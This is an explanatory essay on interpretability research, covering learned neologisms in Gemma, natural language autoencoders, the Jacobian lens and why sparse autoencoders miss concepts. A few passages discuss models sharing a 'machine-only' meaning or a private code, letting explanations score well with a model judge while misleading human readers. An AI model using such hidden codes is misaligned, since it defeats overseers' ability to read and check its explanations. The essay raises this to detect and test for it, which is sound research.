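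For example, Gemma's usual answers averaged 42.9 sentences, and the training examples for one-sentence answers averaged 1.2. The new word closed 98% of this gap, bringing the average answer to about two sentences. Across the seven concepts, the average was 92%.

The researchers then prompted Gemma to explain what the words meant. Gemma had never been given a description of any of them, but its output described responses matching the word for wrong answers as showing "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt". This is surprising because training had only adjusted an embedding to produce a certain behaviour.

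A model's account of itself could still be made up, so the researchers checked it with what they call plug-in evaluation, replacing the new word in the prompt with the model's description. If the description is right, it should produce the same behaviour. They asked Gemma twelve open-ended questions about each word, and a stronger model condensed the answers into one instruction. On average, these instructions closed 83% of the gap, compared with 25% for the first one-word synonym that Gemma offered.

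The instructions did not always work. For a word that made Gemma overuse "like", the instruction closed only 32% of the gap, although the word itself closed all of it.

### A synonym that only machines share

In an early, informal experiment, Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for ten synonyms of a new word that produced one-sentence answers. One was "lack", which seemed unrelated to brevity. But when they asked Gemma for "a lack answer", its average response fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, about 65% of the way to the length of the training examples. "Lack" also reduced the median response of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a different Google model that had never had the new embedding, from 37 sentences to 4.

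Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym, meaning a word that has the same effect on models as the neologism but seems to people to be unrelated to it. Plug-in evaluation shows that the word does affect the length of the answer, so Gemma did not choose it arbitrarily. It is less clear how alien the connection is, because a puzzled person asked for "a lack answer" might well give a brief one too. Some other odd requests also shortened Gemma's answers. Asking for "a text answer" closed 60% of the gap, though asking for "a record answer" had no effect. Comparing "lack" with a large set of random words would show whether its effect is unusual.

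People can also name this concept, since "one sentence long" describes it perfectly, but Gemma's word for it would mislead them. That could matter for automated explanations, because the explainer and the judge are usually both language models. If they shared a private meaning for an ordinary word, an explanation could score well while meaning something else to a human reader. Having human judges check a sample of explanations would detect this, but Chen's shuffled explanations would not, because the explanation would carry information for the model judge.

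Hewitt and colleagues also trained a word for answers to which a stronger Gemini model assigns a higher probability than to its standard answer. With the word, 67% of Gemma's answers met this criterion, compared with 28% when the prompt contained five examples instead. This concept is closer to one that people lack, but the word only lets them ask for such answers and does not explain what makes the answers more probable.

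### Translating activations into English

A neologism starts from examples that a researcher has chosen. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) tried to describe whatever an activation contains, without choosing a concept first. They replaced the features of an SAE with ordinary English.

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models, both copies of the one under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation in place of a token's embedding and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The second, the reconstructor, reads only this text and tries to reproduce the activation. Training rewards the verbalizer for text that leads to a good reconstruction. The researchers measure success as the fraction of variance explained:

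FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h is the real activation, ĥ the reconstruction and h̄ the average activation. A value of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means the text was no more useful than always guessing the average.

This objective does not require the text to make sense to a person, so the two models could in principle develop a private code. To discourage this, the researchers first trained both models on summaries of the preceding text, written by Claude Opus 4.5, and then penalised the verbalizer for moving far from that style. On three Claude models, the FVE was about 0.3 to 0.4 after the training on summaries and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end of training.

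They also tested for a hidden code by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their points or translating them into French. These changes reduced the FVE only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on the ordinary meaning of the text. "Lack" would probably have failed this test, since a French translation would be unlikely to keep its private association with brevity.

These results support the view that existing words can express much of what is in an activation if the description can run to several paragraphs. But an FVE of 0.7 does not mean that 70% of the model's concepts have names. The measure gives more weight to large differences between activations than to small ones, and a concept can affect the output while contributing little to the total variance. Some or all of the missing 30% could still be expressible, since the verbalizer may have left things out or the reconstructor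 may have decoded the description inaccurately.

The explanations also contain many false claims. For a text about Korean historical records, the NLA generated a false claim that the text mentioned a specific historical source. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than claims about details, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The reconstructions improved during training, but the rate of false claims stayed about the same. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading the explanations for their themes and checking any conclusion with other methods.

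The researchers did this for a couplet whose first line ends with "grab it". At the end of that line, the NLA's explanation mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 had already chosen its rhyme. They changed the rabbit in the explanation to a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and steered the model with the difference between the results. About half the time, the model wrote a line with the new rhyme, though some were odd. This is decent evidence that the explanation described something the model uses.

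### Identifying without explaining

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that good reconstruction is the wrong test of an explanation. The text has to identify the activation for the reconstructor, but it doesn't have to describe correctly what the activation does.

Their example is an explanation that says the activation occurs with words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the first claim is enough to reconstruct the activation, deleting the second would not change the score. Replacing the second with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only if the new words changed the reconstruction.

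An experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues partly supports this. Deleting a true claim from an explanation harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but deleting a false claim related to the text also did more harm than deleting an unrelated false claim. We would expect this if claims help the reconstructor when they are close to the right activation, and true claims help more only because they tend to be closer. The experiment tested only claims about the input text, not claims about what the model was doing with it.

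The rabbit experiment partly answers the criticism, because it changed the model's behaviour as the explanation predicted. Šekrst and Geld accept this, but point out that the evidence came from the steering, not the reconstruction score. They suggest separately listing claims about what an activation does, and treating them as hypotheses until someone has tested them by steering or ablation. This seems a fair demand, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues already meet it in many of their case studies.

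*How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a post on the Alignment Forum, shows why it is hard to reject an explanation outright. If a natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes a baking recipe as a text about dogs, the explanation is implausible, but nobody can rule out that the model's computation involves dogs in some way. The post therefore avoids calling the explanation false.

The criticism is particularly serious for concepts that have no word. If an activation represents something people have never named, the verbalizer could get a high reward by listing the kinds of text in which it occurs and adding the nearest familiar idea. The reader would get fluent English and no sign that the important part was missing, whereas a low interpretability score for an SAE feature at least shows that something has gone wrong.

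### What a model is ready to say

To identify which of a model's concepts it can put into words, researchers at Anthropic looked for directions that generally make the model more likely to say a particular word. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) call this method the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

They measure how a small change to the activation h at one layer and token changes the activation at the last layer, for the same token and every later one. A matrix of numbers, the Jacobian, describes this effect. They average it over token positions and 1,000 prompts to get a matrix J, and then apply the model's own unembedding, W:

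lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J h))

The result is a ranking of all the tokens in the vocabulary. High-ranking tokens are those the activation would, on average, make the model more likely to output now or later. The averaging removes effects specific to one prompt.

The lens often shows words that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. For example, it showed "halfway" and "done" while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was counting to five. Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the set of activations that can be built by combining a few of the lens's word directions. When they suppressed the J-space, the model could still write fluently, parse its input and make many simple inferences, but it performed poorly on more complex reasoning.

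In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, an outside commentary on the work, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) describe the J-space as a reportable part of a band of intermediate layers. Most of the model's features lie outside the J-space, so by this measure, much of what a model represents is not something it is about to put into words.

People may still be able to describe a feature that the lens misses. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares the J-space to the small part of brain activity that a person can report, such as a plan to go shopping, and contrasts it with the circuits that control breathing. People can't describe those circuits by introspection, but physiologists can study and explain them. A feature that helps a model copy words could be similar. It promotes different words in different texts, so averaging over many prompts would largely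 cancel its effects, and the lens would probably miss it. People could still explain the feature briefly as "helps copy earlier words".

The lens also cannot show whether the J-space contains concepts that people have no word for. It labels each direction with a single token from the existing vocabulary. Gurnee and colleagues count this as a limitation because many concepts need several tokens, and they describe extensions for longer phrases. Even with these extensions, a concept that no phrase captures would appear as a mixture of loosely related words, or not at all.

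A model can therefore name some things that are absent from its output, and an NLA can help it describe them at greater length. None of these methods has yet been shown to let a model correctly name a concept that people had been unable to describe. Neologism learning comes closest in principle, because it can attach a new word to any behaviour that has examples, but the model can still only explain that word to a person using existing words.

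### Whether concepts will converge

One objection is that the problem might gradually disappear as models improve, because larger models have acquired more and more concepts that people recognise.

There is some evidence that machines arrive at human concepts without copying them. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath et al., 2022) found that many human chess concepts could be predicted accurately from AlphaZero's activations, although it had never seen a human game. Some concepts may be useful to any strong player, human or machine. Many of the concepts became predictable around the stage of training when AlphaZero's knowledge of openings was developing rapidly.

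But the rest of M need not shrink as the overlap grows, since a stronger model could have every human concept and many others as well. In their position paper, Hewitt and colleagues argue that systems better than people at some task will probably widen the gap, because people do not yet know how to do what those systems do. They also point out that changing one apparently meaningless word in a prompt can drastically change a model's response, for reasons that people don't understand.

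AlphaZero is their best evidence, since it seems to have both familiar and new concepts. But it may be a poor guide to language models, because it learned without any human examples, while a language model learns mainly from text that people wrote, using concepts they mostly had words for. This should make a language model's concepts more familiar. On the other hand, predicting text accurately may require tracking patterns that no writer noticed. The existing evidence doesn't show which effect is larger, and it gives no strong reason to expect a language model's concepts to match people's completely.

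### Missing words and missing explanations

Another objection is that existing words are enough, because people can combine them into descriptions of any length. Hewitt and colleagues agree that it may be possible to describe any concept in natural language, but reply mainly that long descriptions are inconvenient. Without the word "house", people would have to describe a house every time they mentioned one, which would be tedious and would make it harder to form new ideas such as "houseboat".

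This makes their position less radical than the paper's title suggests. The Dutch word "gezelligheid" has no exact English equivalent, but they can roughly explain it in a short phrase about warmth, cosiness and friendship. If a machine's concept is like this, people could understand it even though they have no word for it yet. The success of the long instructions in plug-in evaluation suggests that such explanations work for simple concepts, but the test was easy because all of those concepts came from people.

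A description can also be accurate but useless. Suppose the only accurate description of a feature is a list of 10,000 unrelated situations in which it is active. The list uses ordinary words, but nobody could remember it or apply it to new cases. Inventing a name for the feature would make it easier to mention but no easier to understand. Hewitt and colleagues also distinguish between referring to a concept and understanding it. They draw on the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea that people can, with help, learn things slightly beyond what they already know. They suggest that a useful new word should refer to something within that range.

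Whether a concept can be explained therefore depends partly on who is trying to understand it. Schut and colleagues chose world champions because they expected that weaker players would not understand the concepts. The form of the explanation also matters, since a person may learn from examples a concept that nobody can yet describe.

Failed descriptions are therefore not enough to show that a concept has no explanation a person could follow. Well-prepared people would also have to fail to learn it from many examples. The five chess concepts on which the grandmasters did not improve fall far short of this standard, because only one grandmaster attempted each concept, with limited time and about four puzzles before and after. Schut and colleagues suggest giving players longer and letting them try their own moves against AlphaZero, to find out why it does not choose them. If the players still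 did not improve, that would be better evidence that the concept is beyond them.

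## How the training objective leaves concepts out

An SAE can lack a feature for a concept that people would easily understand. During training, a feature develops only if it lowers the loss, regardless of what the feature means or whether the model uses it.

### Which concepts earn a feature

Suppose a feature is active on a share p of tokens. Each time it is active, it removes an amount g from the squared reconstruction error and adds the penalty λ to the loss. On all other tokens it changes nothing. Averaged over the training text, it lowers the loss by

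p(g − λ)

If this is negative, the SAE does better without the feature. Here are three imaginary concepts, with λ = 0.1:

| Concept | Share of tokens (p) | Error removed when active (g) | Net value p(g − λ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, common and fairly strong | 0.4 | 0.3 | +0.08 |
| B, rare and very strong | 0.001 | 2 | +0.0019 |
| C, common and faint | 0.2 | 0.05 | −0.01 |

The penalty excludes faint concepts such as C, however large the SAE is, because each activation of a feature for C would add 0.1 to the loss and remove only 0.05. Rare concepts such as B are left out when the SAE has too few features. A feature for B would lower the loss, but one for A would lower it 42 times as much, so an SAE with room for only one of them would keep A.

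This is only an illustration, because it treats each feature in isolation. Real features overlap and partly remove the same error, so the value of one depends on which others the SAE already has. A TopK SAE has no λ and instead keeps only the k largest activations on each token, but it is likely to leave out a faint concept too.

### Faint concepts

The value of g depends on how much of the activation a concept accounts for, which may differ from how much the concept matters. Concept C would still have a net value of −0.01 even if it determined whether a model refused a request.

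One response is to lower λ. Any value below 0.05 would give C a feature, but more features would then be active on each token, and they might be harder to interpret. The evidence is mixed. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues, 2025) found that TopK SAEs with 128 active features tended to have lower detection scores than those with 32. But *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), which presents a set of SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models, reports that having more active features did not significantly affect interpretability.

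The conflict may come from how the researchers trained the SAEs. Balagansky and colleagues also trained an SAE to reconstruct each activation from its single strongest feature, its two strongest, and so on up to 128. This SAE's features scored almost as well for readability with 128 active as with 32. Training this way may therefore keep fainter concepts without making the features less readable, though the researchers tested this on one model and used only automated scores.

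Another response is to change what counts as an error. McDougall and colleagues fine-tuned some of their SAEs with an extra loss term that measures how much the model's predictions change when the reconstruction replaces the real activation. In principle, an SAE trained this way can learn a feature for a faint concept if the concept affects the output enough.

### Rare concepts and the size of the SAE

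The best-known evidence on rare concepts comes from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), which trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's production models. One of its main results was that how often a concept occurs appears to be systematically related to how large an SAE must be to have a feature for it. The net value p(g − λ) predicts such a relationship, since rarer concepts have lower net value and so get features only as the SAE grows.

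The largest SAE had 32 times as many features as the smallest, but only about 11 times as many that were active at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens. The features that were never active, called dead features, made up about 2% of the smallest SAE, 35% of the middle one and 65% of the largest. Some of them may just have been rare, since a feature that is active on one token in 10 million would be absent from a sample of that size 37% of the time. But Templeton and colleagues expected better training to reduce the number of dead features, which suggests that they regarded many of them as wasted.

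Later work has tried changing the training text instead. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) argue in *Resurrecting the Salmon* that an SAE trained on broad text spends its limited number of features on frequent, generic patterns. They trained SAEs for Gemma 2 on 195,000 clinical questions and answers, and these explained up to 20% more of the variance than SAEs trained on broad text.

The same formula shows why this should help. If a concept appears only in medical text, and medical text makes up 1% of the general training data, training on medical text alone multiplies p by 100. Concept B's net value would rise from 0.0019 to 0.19, more than twice A's in the original table. However, somebody has to choose the domain in advance. This works well for a hospital but is less useful to someone looking for concepts nobody expected.

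It is still unclear how much a typical SAE misses. McDougall and colleagues list this as an open problem. They note that SAEs completely miss some features that wider SAEs capture, and ask how much that matters in practice.

### A penalty on frequent features

Under the ordinary penalty, the common concept A is the least likely of the three to be left out. But common features are often the hardest to interpret, and some researchers have changed the loss to remove them.

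Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed such a penalty in 2025. They point out that the L0 penalty depends only on the average density of the features. Two features that are each active on 20% of tokens incur the same penalty as one active on 39.9% and another on 0.1%. The loss therefore doesn't discourage a few very dense features, as long as they reduce the error.

The new penalty adds a term that grows with the square of each feature's density:

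λ Σ pᵢ(1 + pᵢ/p₀)

Here pᵢ is the density of feature i, and p₀ is the density at which the added term equals the ordinary one. The penalty is about the same as before for features with densities well below p₀. The researchers considered penalising only the square, but that would have penalised rare features too little and pushed all the densities towards the average.

They wanted to suppress features active on more than about 10% of tokens, so suppose p₀ is 0.1. The extra penalty on concept A is then λp²/0.1, or 0.16, which lowers its net value from +0.08 to −0.08. To be worth keeping, A would have to remove 0.5 of error each time it is active, up from 0.1. The extra penalty on B is one millionth, too small to affect it. The SAE therefore drops A, which the ordinary loss would have chosen first.

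The case for weighting interpretability scores by feature density is that the usual average hides dense features. Suppose an SAE has 99,000 features that are each active on 0.01% of tokens and score 0.9, and 1,000 that are each active on half of all tokens and score 0.5. The average score is about 0.90, but on a typical token, about 10 of the high-scoring features are active alongside 500 of the low-scoring ones. Weighting each feature by its density gives an average of 0.51, which better reflects what someone would see on a real token.

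Smith and colleagues tested the penalty with SAEs of about 131,000 features on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. It largely removed the high-density features and had little effect on the rest. At the same sparsity, reconstruction was slightly worse than with an ordinary JumpReLU SAE but still compared well with TopK. The plain average of the interpretability scores showed no clear pattern, while the density-weighted average tended to improve. Past a certain point, the weighted average also rose as more features were active, which the researchers could not explain and which was the opposite of the trend in other kinds of SAE.

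One objection to the penalty is that dense features may be real. A commenter on *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, the part of the team's post that introduced the penalty, suggested that these features might span a dense part of the activation or belong to a concept with several dimensions. If so, splitting them into rarer features could raise the scores while moving the SAE further from what the model represents. A team member replied that this was plausible, and that they were sharing an interesting idea rather than a method they were confident was better.

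The later study by Sun and colleagues strengthens the objection, because a density penalty applies in the same way to the dense features for which they found a function and to those that are noise.

Smith and colleagues also worried that the penalty might only split a dense feature into several rarer ones that are just as hard to interpret. Under the formula, this could happen if four features replaced A, each covering a different tenth of the tokens. Each would have a net value of 0.1 × (0.3 − 0.1) − 0.01, or +0.01, for a total of +0.04. Training would therefore favour keeping all four, although it would not favour a single feature for the whole concept.

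Reconstruction gets only slightly worse, which fits this explanation. Dense features probably account for a lot of the activation, so dropping their content altogether should have worsened it more. If so, most of the content is still in the reconstruction, but split into pieces with arbitrary boundaries. Measuring how much of the dense part each SAE reconstructs would help settle this.

McDougall and colleagues adopted a modified version of the penalty for Gemma Scope 2. Their main penalty keeps the number of active features close to a target, and a second one penalises dense features. With an aggressive setting, they eliminated every feature active on more than 10% of tokens. Sun and colleagues found a single feature in Gemma 2 that separates content words from grammatical ones. Researchers using the Gemma Scope 2 SAEs are therefore unlikely to find such a feature, even if Gemma 3 represents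 that distinction.

### General concepts with holes

An SAE can also leave out a general concept when a more specific one is present, which is called feature absorption. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations* (Dorrell, 2026) describes an example from Chanin and colleagues (2024), in which an SAE has one feature for words that start with S and another for the word "short". We would expect both to be active on "short", but only the second is.

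The sparsity penalty causes this. Suppose the activation for "short" is the sum of a direction for starting with S and a direction for everything else about the word. Two features could represent these separately, with a penalty of 2λ. If the direction of the "short" feature includes the part for S, that feature can reconstruct the whole activation alone, with a penalty of λ. The general feature for starting with S then doesn't activate on "short", which lowers the penalty by λ each time the word appears and leaves the reconstruction just as good.

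If enough common words get their own features, the general feature covers only the rest. Suppose words with their own features make up 60% of all words starting with S. The general feature is active on the other 40%, and someone reading those texts would reasonably describe it as "words starting with S". That description fits every text they see, but the feature is inactive on most words that start with S. Tian and colleagues' sensitivity test could reveal this kind of gap.

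The SAE's direction for "short" still includes the first letter, so the information is preserved, but the concept no longer corresponds to one feature. A researcher who ablated the general first-letter feature to test whether the model uses first letters would see no change on "short", and might wrongly conclude that the model does not use the first letter there.

Feature splitting replaces a general feature with narrower ones. Bricken and colleagues found that a small SAE had one feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. A larger SAE had separate features for base64 digits, base64 letters, and base64 that encodes ordinary text. Each is easier to describe than most features, but none represents base64 as a whole.

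An SAE can also merge independent concepts. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat et al., 2026) gives the example of a feature for red triangles that replaces separate features for red and for triangles. With four colours and five shapes, nine separate features could describe every combination, with two active at a time. An SAE with enough room could instead use twenty combined features with only one active at a time, which would lower the sparsity penalty by λ on every token. An explainer would describe all twenty well, but the SAE would have no feature for red.

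### What an optimal SAE can contain

Dorrell's theory shows that splitting and absorption result from the training objective. It describes an idealised SAE that finds the best possible feature values for each activation, without the limits of a real encoder. The loss penalises the sum of the feature values, as in early SAEs.

At an optimum, no small change to the features can lower the loss, and this restricts how any two features may relate. Let z be the value of one feature, which is sometimes zero, and m its average over all tokens. Now look only at tokens where a second feature is off, and record the smallest and largest values of

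(z − m) / m

If θ is the angle between the directions of the two features, then −cos θ must lie between these two values.

Unrelated concepts easily satisfy this condition. Suppose a "cat" feature has the value 1 on 1% of tokens, so m is 0.01. Among tokens where a "bridge" feature is off, some mention cats and some do not, so the expression ranges from −1 to 99. Every cosine lies in that range, so the two features can have any directions.

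Every labrador is a dog, so when "dog" is off, "labrador" is always off too, and the expression can only be −1. That requires cos θ to be 1, which means the two features would have the same direction and be one feature. An optimal SAE therefore cannot contain both. It can instead have a feature for each breed (splitting) or restrict "dog" to dogs that are not labradors (absorption).

Even if a model represents "dog" and "labrador" along their own directions, the SAE that scores best on the training objective would not have separate features for the two. The lack of a general "dog" feature in an SAE is therefore no evidence that the model lacks the concept.

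Dorrell checked about 14 million pairs of features in an SAE for GPT-2 small and found no violations of the condition on the web text it was trained on. This is a fairly weak test, because one token where "labrador" is strongly active without "dog" can satisfy the condition. But Dorrell found violations when running the same SAE on French and German Wikipedia or on computer code. On French text, a feature for French loan words was active nearly everywhere, including whenever a feature for words like "as" was active. Some features therefore formed a hierarchy in French but not in English, so an SAE suited to one kind of text may divide another kind badly.

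Dorrell acknowledges that the conditions are necessary but not sufficient, that they ignore the encoder, and that the tests covered only pairs and small sets of features. The conditions rule out some sets of features, but they do not predict which set an SAE will learn.

### What can stay in the error

Similarly, under the theory, when a concept has no feature, an existing feature with an overlapping direction will come to represent part of it if the gain in reconstruction is greater than the penalty.

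Suppose the missing concept has strength a on a share p of tokens and occurs independently of the SAE's features. If it is rare enough, Dorrell's condition reduces to a limit on how similar its direction can be to that of any feature:

cos θ ≤ λ / (a(1 − p))

With λ = 0.1, a = 1 and p = 0.01, the limit is about 0.10. The concept can stay in the error if every feature is nearly perpendicular to it or points away from it. If a is 2, the limit falls to about 0.05, so a stronger concept is harder to leave out. A larger λ raises the limit, making the concept easier to leave out.

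A concept that depends on another is less likely to stay in the SAE's reconstruction error. If an SAE has a "dog" feature but none for "labrador", an optimal SAE has to include some of the labrador direction in "dog", even if the two directions are perpendicular in the model. Steering with the "dog" feature might then produce more labradors than its description suggests.

These conditions only cover adjustments to existing features. Dorrell also shows that adding a new feature would help whenever the remaining error on any token has a length greater than λ. An ideal SAE with unlimited features would therefore leave out only what is fainter than λ, however rare the stronger parts are. Likewise, in p(g − λ), p affects how much a feature is worth but not whether it is worth having. The many dead features in Claude's largest SAE suggest that real training falls well short of this ideal.

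### Why dense features come in opposed pairs

One explanation for the opposed pairs of dense features is that training partly failed. Gao and colleagues conjectured this after finding such pairs among the densest features of GPT-2 small, where the less dense feature of each pair always seemed uninterpretable. They suggested that the less dense feature was cancelling out activity that the denser one should not have had.

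Dorrell argues that an ideal SAE would have the pairs too. When a single quantity varies along one direction and the penalty is very small, the SAE's bias settles at the quantity's median. If the quantity is at its minimum on more than half of all tokens, the median is that minimum, and one feature can represent everything above it. Otherwise, some values lie on each side of the median, and the SAE needs one feature for each side. Dorrell proves that it never needs a third, even if a few tokens have extreme values.

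The theory also predicts that neither feature will be active on more than half of all tokens, which matches the densities Sun and colleagues observed. They also found that the pairs disappear in an SAE that allows negative values. It is not clear why allowing negative values would remove the second feature if it were only correcting mistakes in the first. Dorrell's explanation therefore seems better for most pairs, though some could still be failures of training.

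If this is right, a pair's direction comes from the model and its dividing point from the training text. For example, one feature might mean "further into the sentence than the median token", a boundary that no person would choose and that the model may not use.

### Several equally good answers

Even a fixed set of features can describe the same activation in more than one way. Suppose an SAE has features with the directions (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1), explained as "French", "French legal text" and "legal text". The activation (1.6, 0.8) equals the first direction plus the second, but it also equals 1.6 times the first plus 0.8 times the third.

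Both versions use two features and have no error, so L0 and reconstruction error cannot distinguish them. A penalty on the sum of the feature values would favour the first version, which totals 2 against the second's 2.4, but there is no obvious reason why the version with the smaller sum should be closer to what the model represents. In practice, researchers explain whichever version the encoder produces.

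Training runs on the same model and text can also produce different features. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, an earlier workshop version of the dense-feature study, reports that SAEs with different random starting points learned the same dense subspace but divided it into different features. A concept might therefore have its own feature in one run and be spread over several in another. Finding no feature for a concept in one SAE is weak evidence that the model lacks the concept, and training a few more SAEs is a sensible check.

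### Matryoshka and tree SAEs

Most attempts to keep general concepts change the loss so that absorption no longer pays. A Matryoshka SAE, named after the nested Russian dolls, arranges its features in nested groups. The smallest group has to reconstruct the activation by itself, then a larger group containing it has to do the same, and so on up to the full SAE. The loss adds up the errors:

L = Σ ‖x − x̂ₗ‖²

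where x̂ₗ is the reconstruction from group l.

Suppose the smallest group contains a general feature for "starts with S", and the feature for "short" appears only in a larger group. If the general feature doesn't activate on "short", the smallest group's reconstruction lacks the first letter. With g = 0.3 and λ = 0.1, leaving the general feature inactive reduces the sparsity penalty by 0.1 but increases the reconstruction error by 0.3, so the feature should stay active. This protects it only from absorption by features outside its group, since two features in the same group can still absorb each other.

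The LessWrong post *a bunch of matryoshka saes* predicts that Matryoshka SAEs will be much better than standard ones at finding frequent, general concepts such as parts of speech. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says that every SAE in the release uses a version of the Matryoshka loss, together with the penalty on frequent features. The two partly conflict. The Matryoshka loss favours a feature for nouns, but the frequency penalty discourages it if nouns make up more than 10% of tokens.

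Cao and colleagues build a hierarchy of features into the SAE. In their tree SAE, each specific feature has a parent and can be active only when its parent is. An optimal ordinary SAE cannot have this arrangement. The features form levels, and the loss requires each level, together with those above it, to reconstruct the activation.

In a comparison of SAEs on layer 5 of GPT-2 small, each with about 24,000 features, Matryoshka and tree SAEs both had clearly less splitting and absorption than a TopK SAE, with similar or slightly better interpretability scores. The tree SAE reconstructed activations better than the other two, but Matryoshka SAEs had slightly fewer combined features like "red triangle". A fourth design, which chooses features one after another, had the best reconstruction but more absorption and splitting than TopK, and its features were less interpretable. Good reconstruction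 is therefore a poor guide to whether an SAE avoids splitting or absorbing general concepts.

It is also hard to tell whether a hierarchy is real. The usual test is whether the parent is active whenever the child is, but a feature that is active on a fifth of all tokens can pass this test with many unrelated children. In one case, a feature for times such as "today" and "morning" appeared to be the parent of a feature for "Republican" and "Democrat", because the time feature was also weakly active on those words. Cao and colleagues therefore also require both features to point towards the child's concept, as estimated by a separate classifier. Tree SAEs had substantially more pairs that met this standard than the others, but some of their pairs still failed it.

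The tree SAE also had many more dead features than the other designs, because a child feature can't learn anything while its parent is inactive. The researchers periodically moved dead child features to more active parents, which helped but did not solve the problem. Dead features could make rare concepts harder to capture, since the SAE needs spare features to represent them. The new losses still measure squared error, so a concept that is faint at every level is hardly more likely to get a feature than before.

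## How selecting features for interpretability leaves concepts out

After training SAEs, researchers choose which one to use and which of its features to study. If they favour whatever is easiest to explain, they may leave out concepts that an SAE has captured.

### Choosing the SAE with the best score

Researchers often train several SAEs on the same layer. If they choose between them by average interpretability score, they may pass over the SAE whose features most change the model's behaviour.

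In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether more interpretable SAEs are better for steering. They trained 90 SAEs across three language models, five types of SAE and six levels of sparsity. For each SAE, they scored the interpretability of 1,000 features and steered with 100 of them. A language model rated each steered text from 0 to 2 on how well it showed the intended concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a text rated 0 on any of them scores 0.

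They compared the two scores with Kendall's rank correlation, which looks at every pair of SAEs:

τ = (pairs that both scores rank the same way − pairs they rank in opposite ways) / all pairs

Across all 90 SAEs, Kendall's τ between interpretability and steering performance was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable SAE was therefore better for steering in about 65% of pairs, or (1 + 0.298) / 2, and worse in about 35%.

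The correlation was 0.54 among SAEs with about 50 active features per token, 0.18 among those with 160, and −0.22 among those with 520. Each group had only 15 SAEs, and only the correlation for the sparsest group was clearly different from zero.

Wang and colleagues then looked for the features with the strongest effects. They amplified each feature and measured the change in

C = −(1/k) Σ log pⱼ

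where the sum covers the k most likely next tokens and pⱼ is the probability of token j. Keeping the features that changed C most, in either direction, more than doubled the average steering score on all three models. On Gemma 2 2B, for example, it rose from 0.133 to 0.328.

They report that the correlation with interpretability vanished after this selection (τ = −0.07). However, this τ measures how interpretability correlates with the percentage improvement in steering, not with the steering score itself. Suppose selection raises a more interpretable SAE's score from 0.2 to 0.5 and a less interpretable one's from 0.1 to 0.25. Both improve by 150%, so interpretability does not predict the improvement, but the more interpretable SAE still scores twice as high. The result therefore doesn't show whether interpretability predicts steering scores among the strongest features.

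The study also compares whole SAEs, so it does not show whether the low-scoring features within an SAE steer well. And features can be important for reasons other than steering. For example, a feature that regulates the model's confidence could matter a great deal even if it can't be used to make the model write about a chosen topic.

Measuring which concepts an SAE lacks is even harder, because nobody has a complete list of what a real model represents. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* by building artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space. About 20 directions were present at a time, and some were far more common than others. They trained four types of SAE with the correct number of features and the correct sparsity. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but a TopK SAE found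 43% of the directions and the other three found only 7% to 9%. The directions they found were almost all common ones.

The TopK SAE found about five times as many directions as the others, but someone choosing between these SAEs by reconstruction would have had no reason to prefer it. An interpretability score could not have helped, because the artificial directions have no meanings to explain. The set-up may be harder than a real model in one respect, since 20 active directions in 100 dimensions are more crowded than 160 active features in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B.

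### Discarding low-scoring features

After choosing an SAE, a researcher might keep only the features above a certain interpretability score. Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025) come closest to measuring what this loses, in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained an SAE with 65,536 features on CLIP, a model that relates images to text. They labelled each feature with the best-fitting of 1,197 visual concepts and used the quality of the fit as its interpretability score.

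To measure steering, they gave a blank white image to LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, and asked what it showed in one word. They fixed one feature at a chosen value and measured how close the answer was in meaning to that feature's label. This table shows the share of features above and below the average on each measure:

| | Steers worse than average | Steers better than average |
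|---|---|---|
| Less interpretable than average | 36.3% | 25.0% |
| More interpretable than average | 19.9% | 18.8% |

Keeping only the features with above-average interpretability would discard 57% of the features that steer the model well. It would discard 61% of all features, so discarding the same number at random would lose only slightly more of those that steer well.

These figures depend on the list of labels. A feature for something not on the list would get a poor label and a low interpretability score. Even if it reliably made LLaVA name the right thing, it would count as bad at steering, because the answer would not match its label. Some of the 36.3% that did badly on both measures may therefore have a clear effect that the test missed.

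Kulkarni and colleagues add up each feature's interpretability and steering scores, then remove the features with the lowest totals, so a feature that is hard to label can be kept if it steers well. Removing the low-scoring features still made the reconstruction worse, which means they had carried some information.

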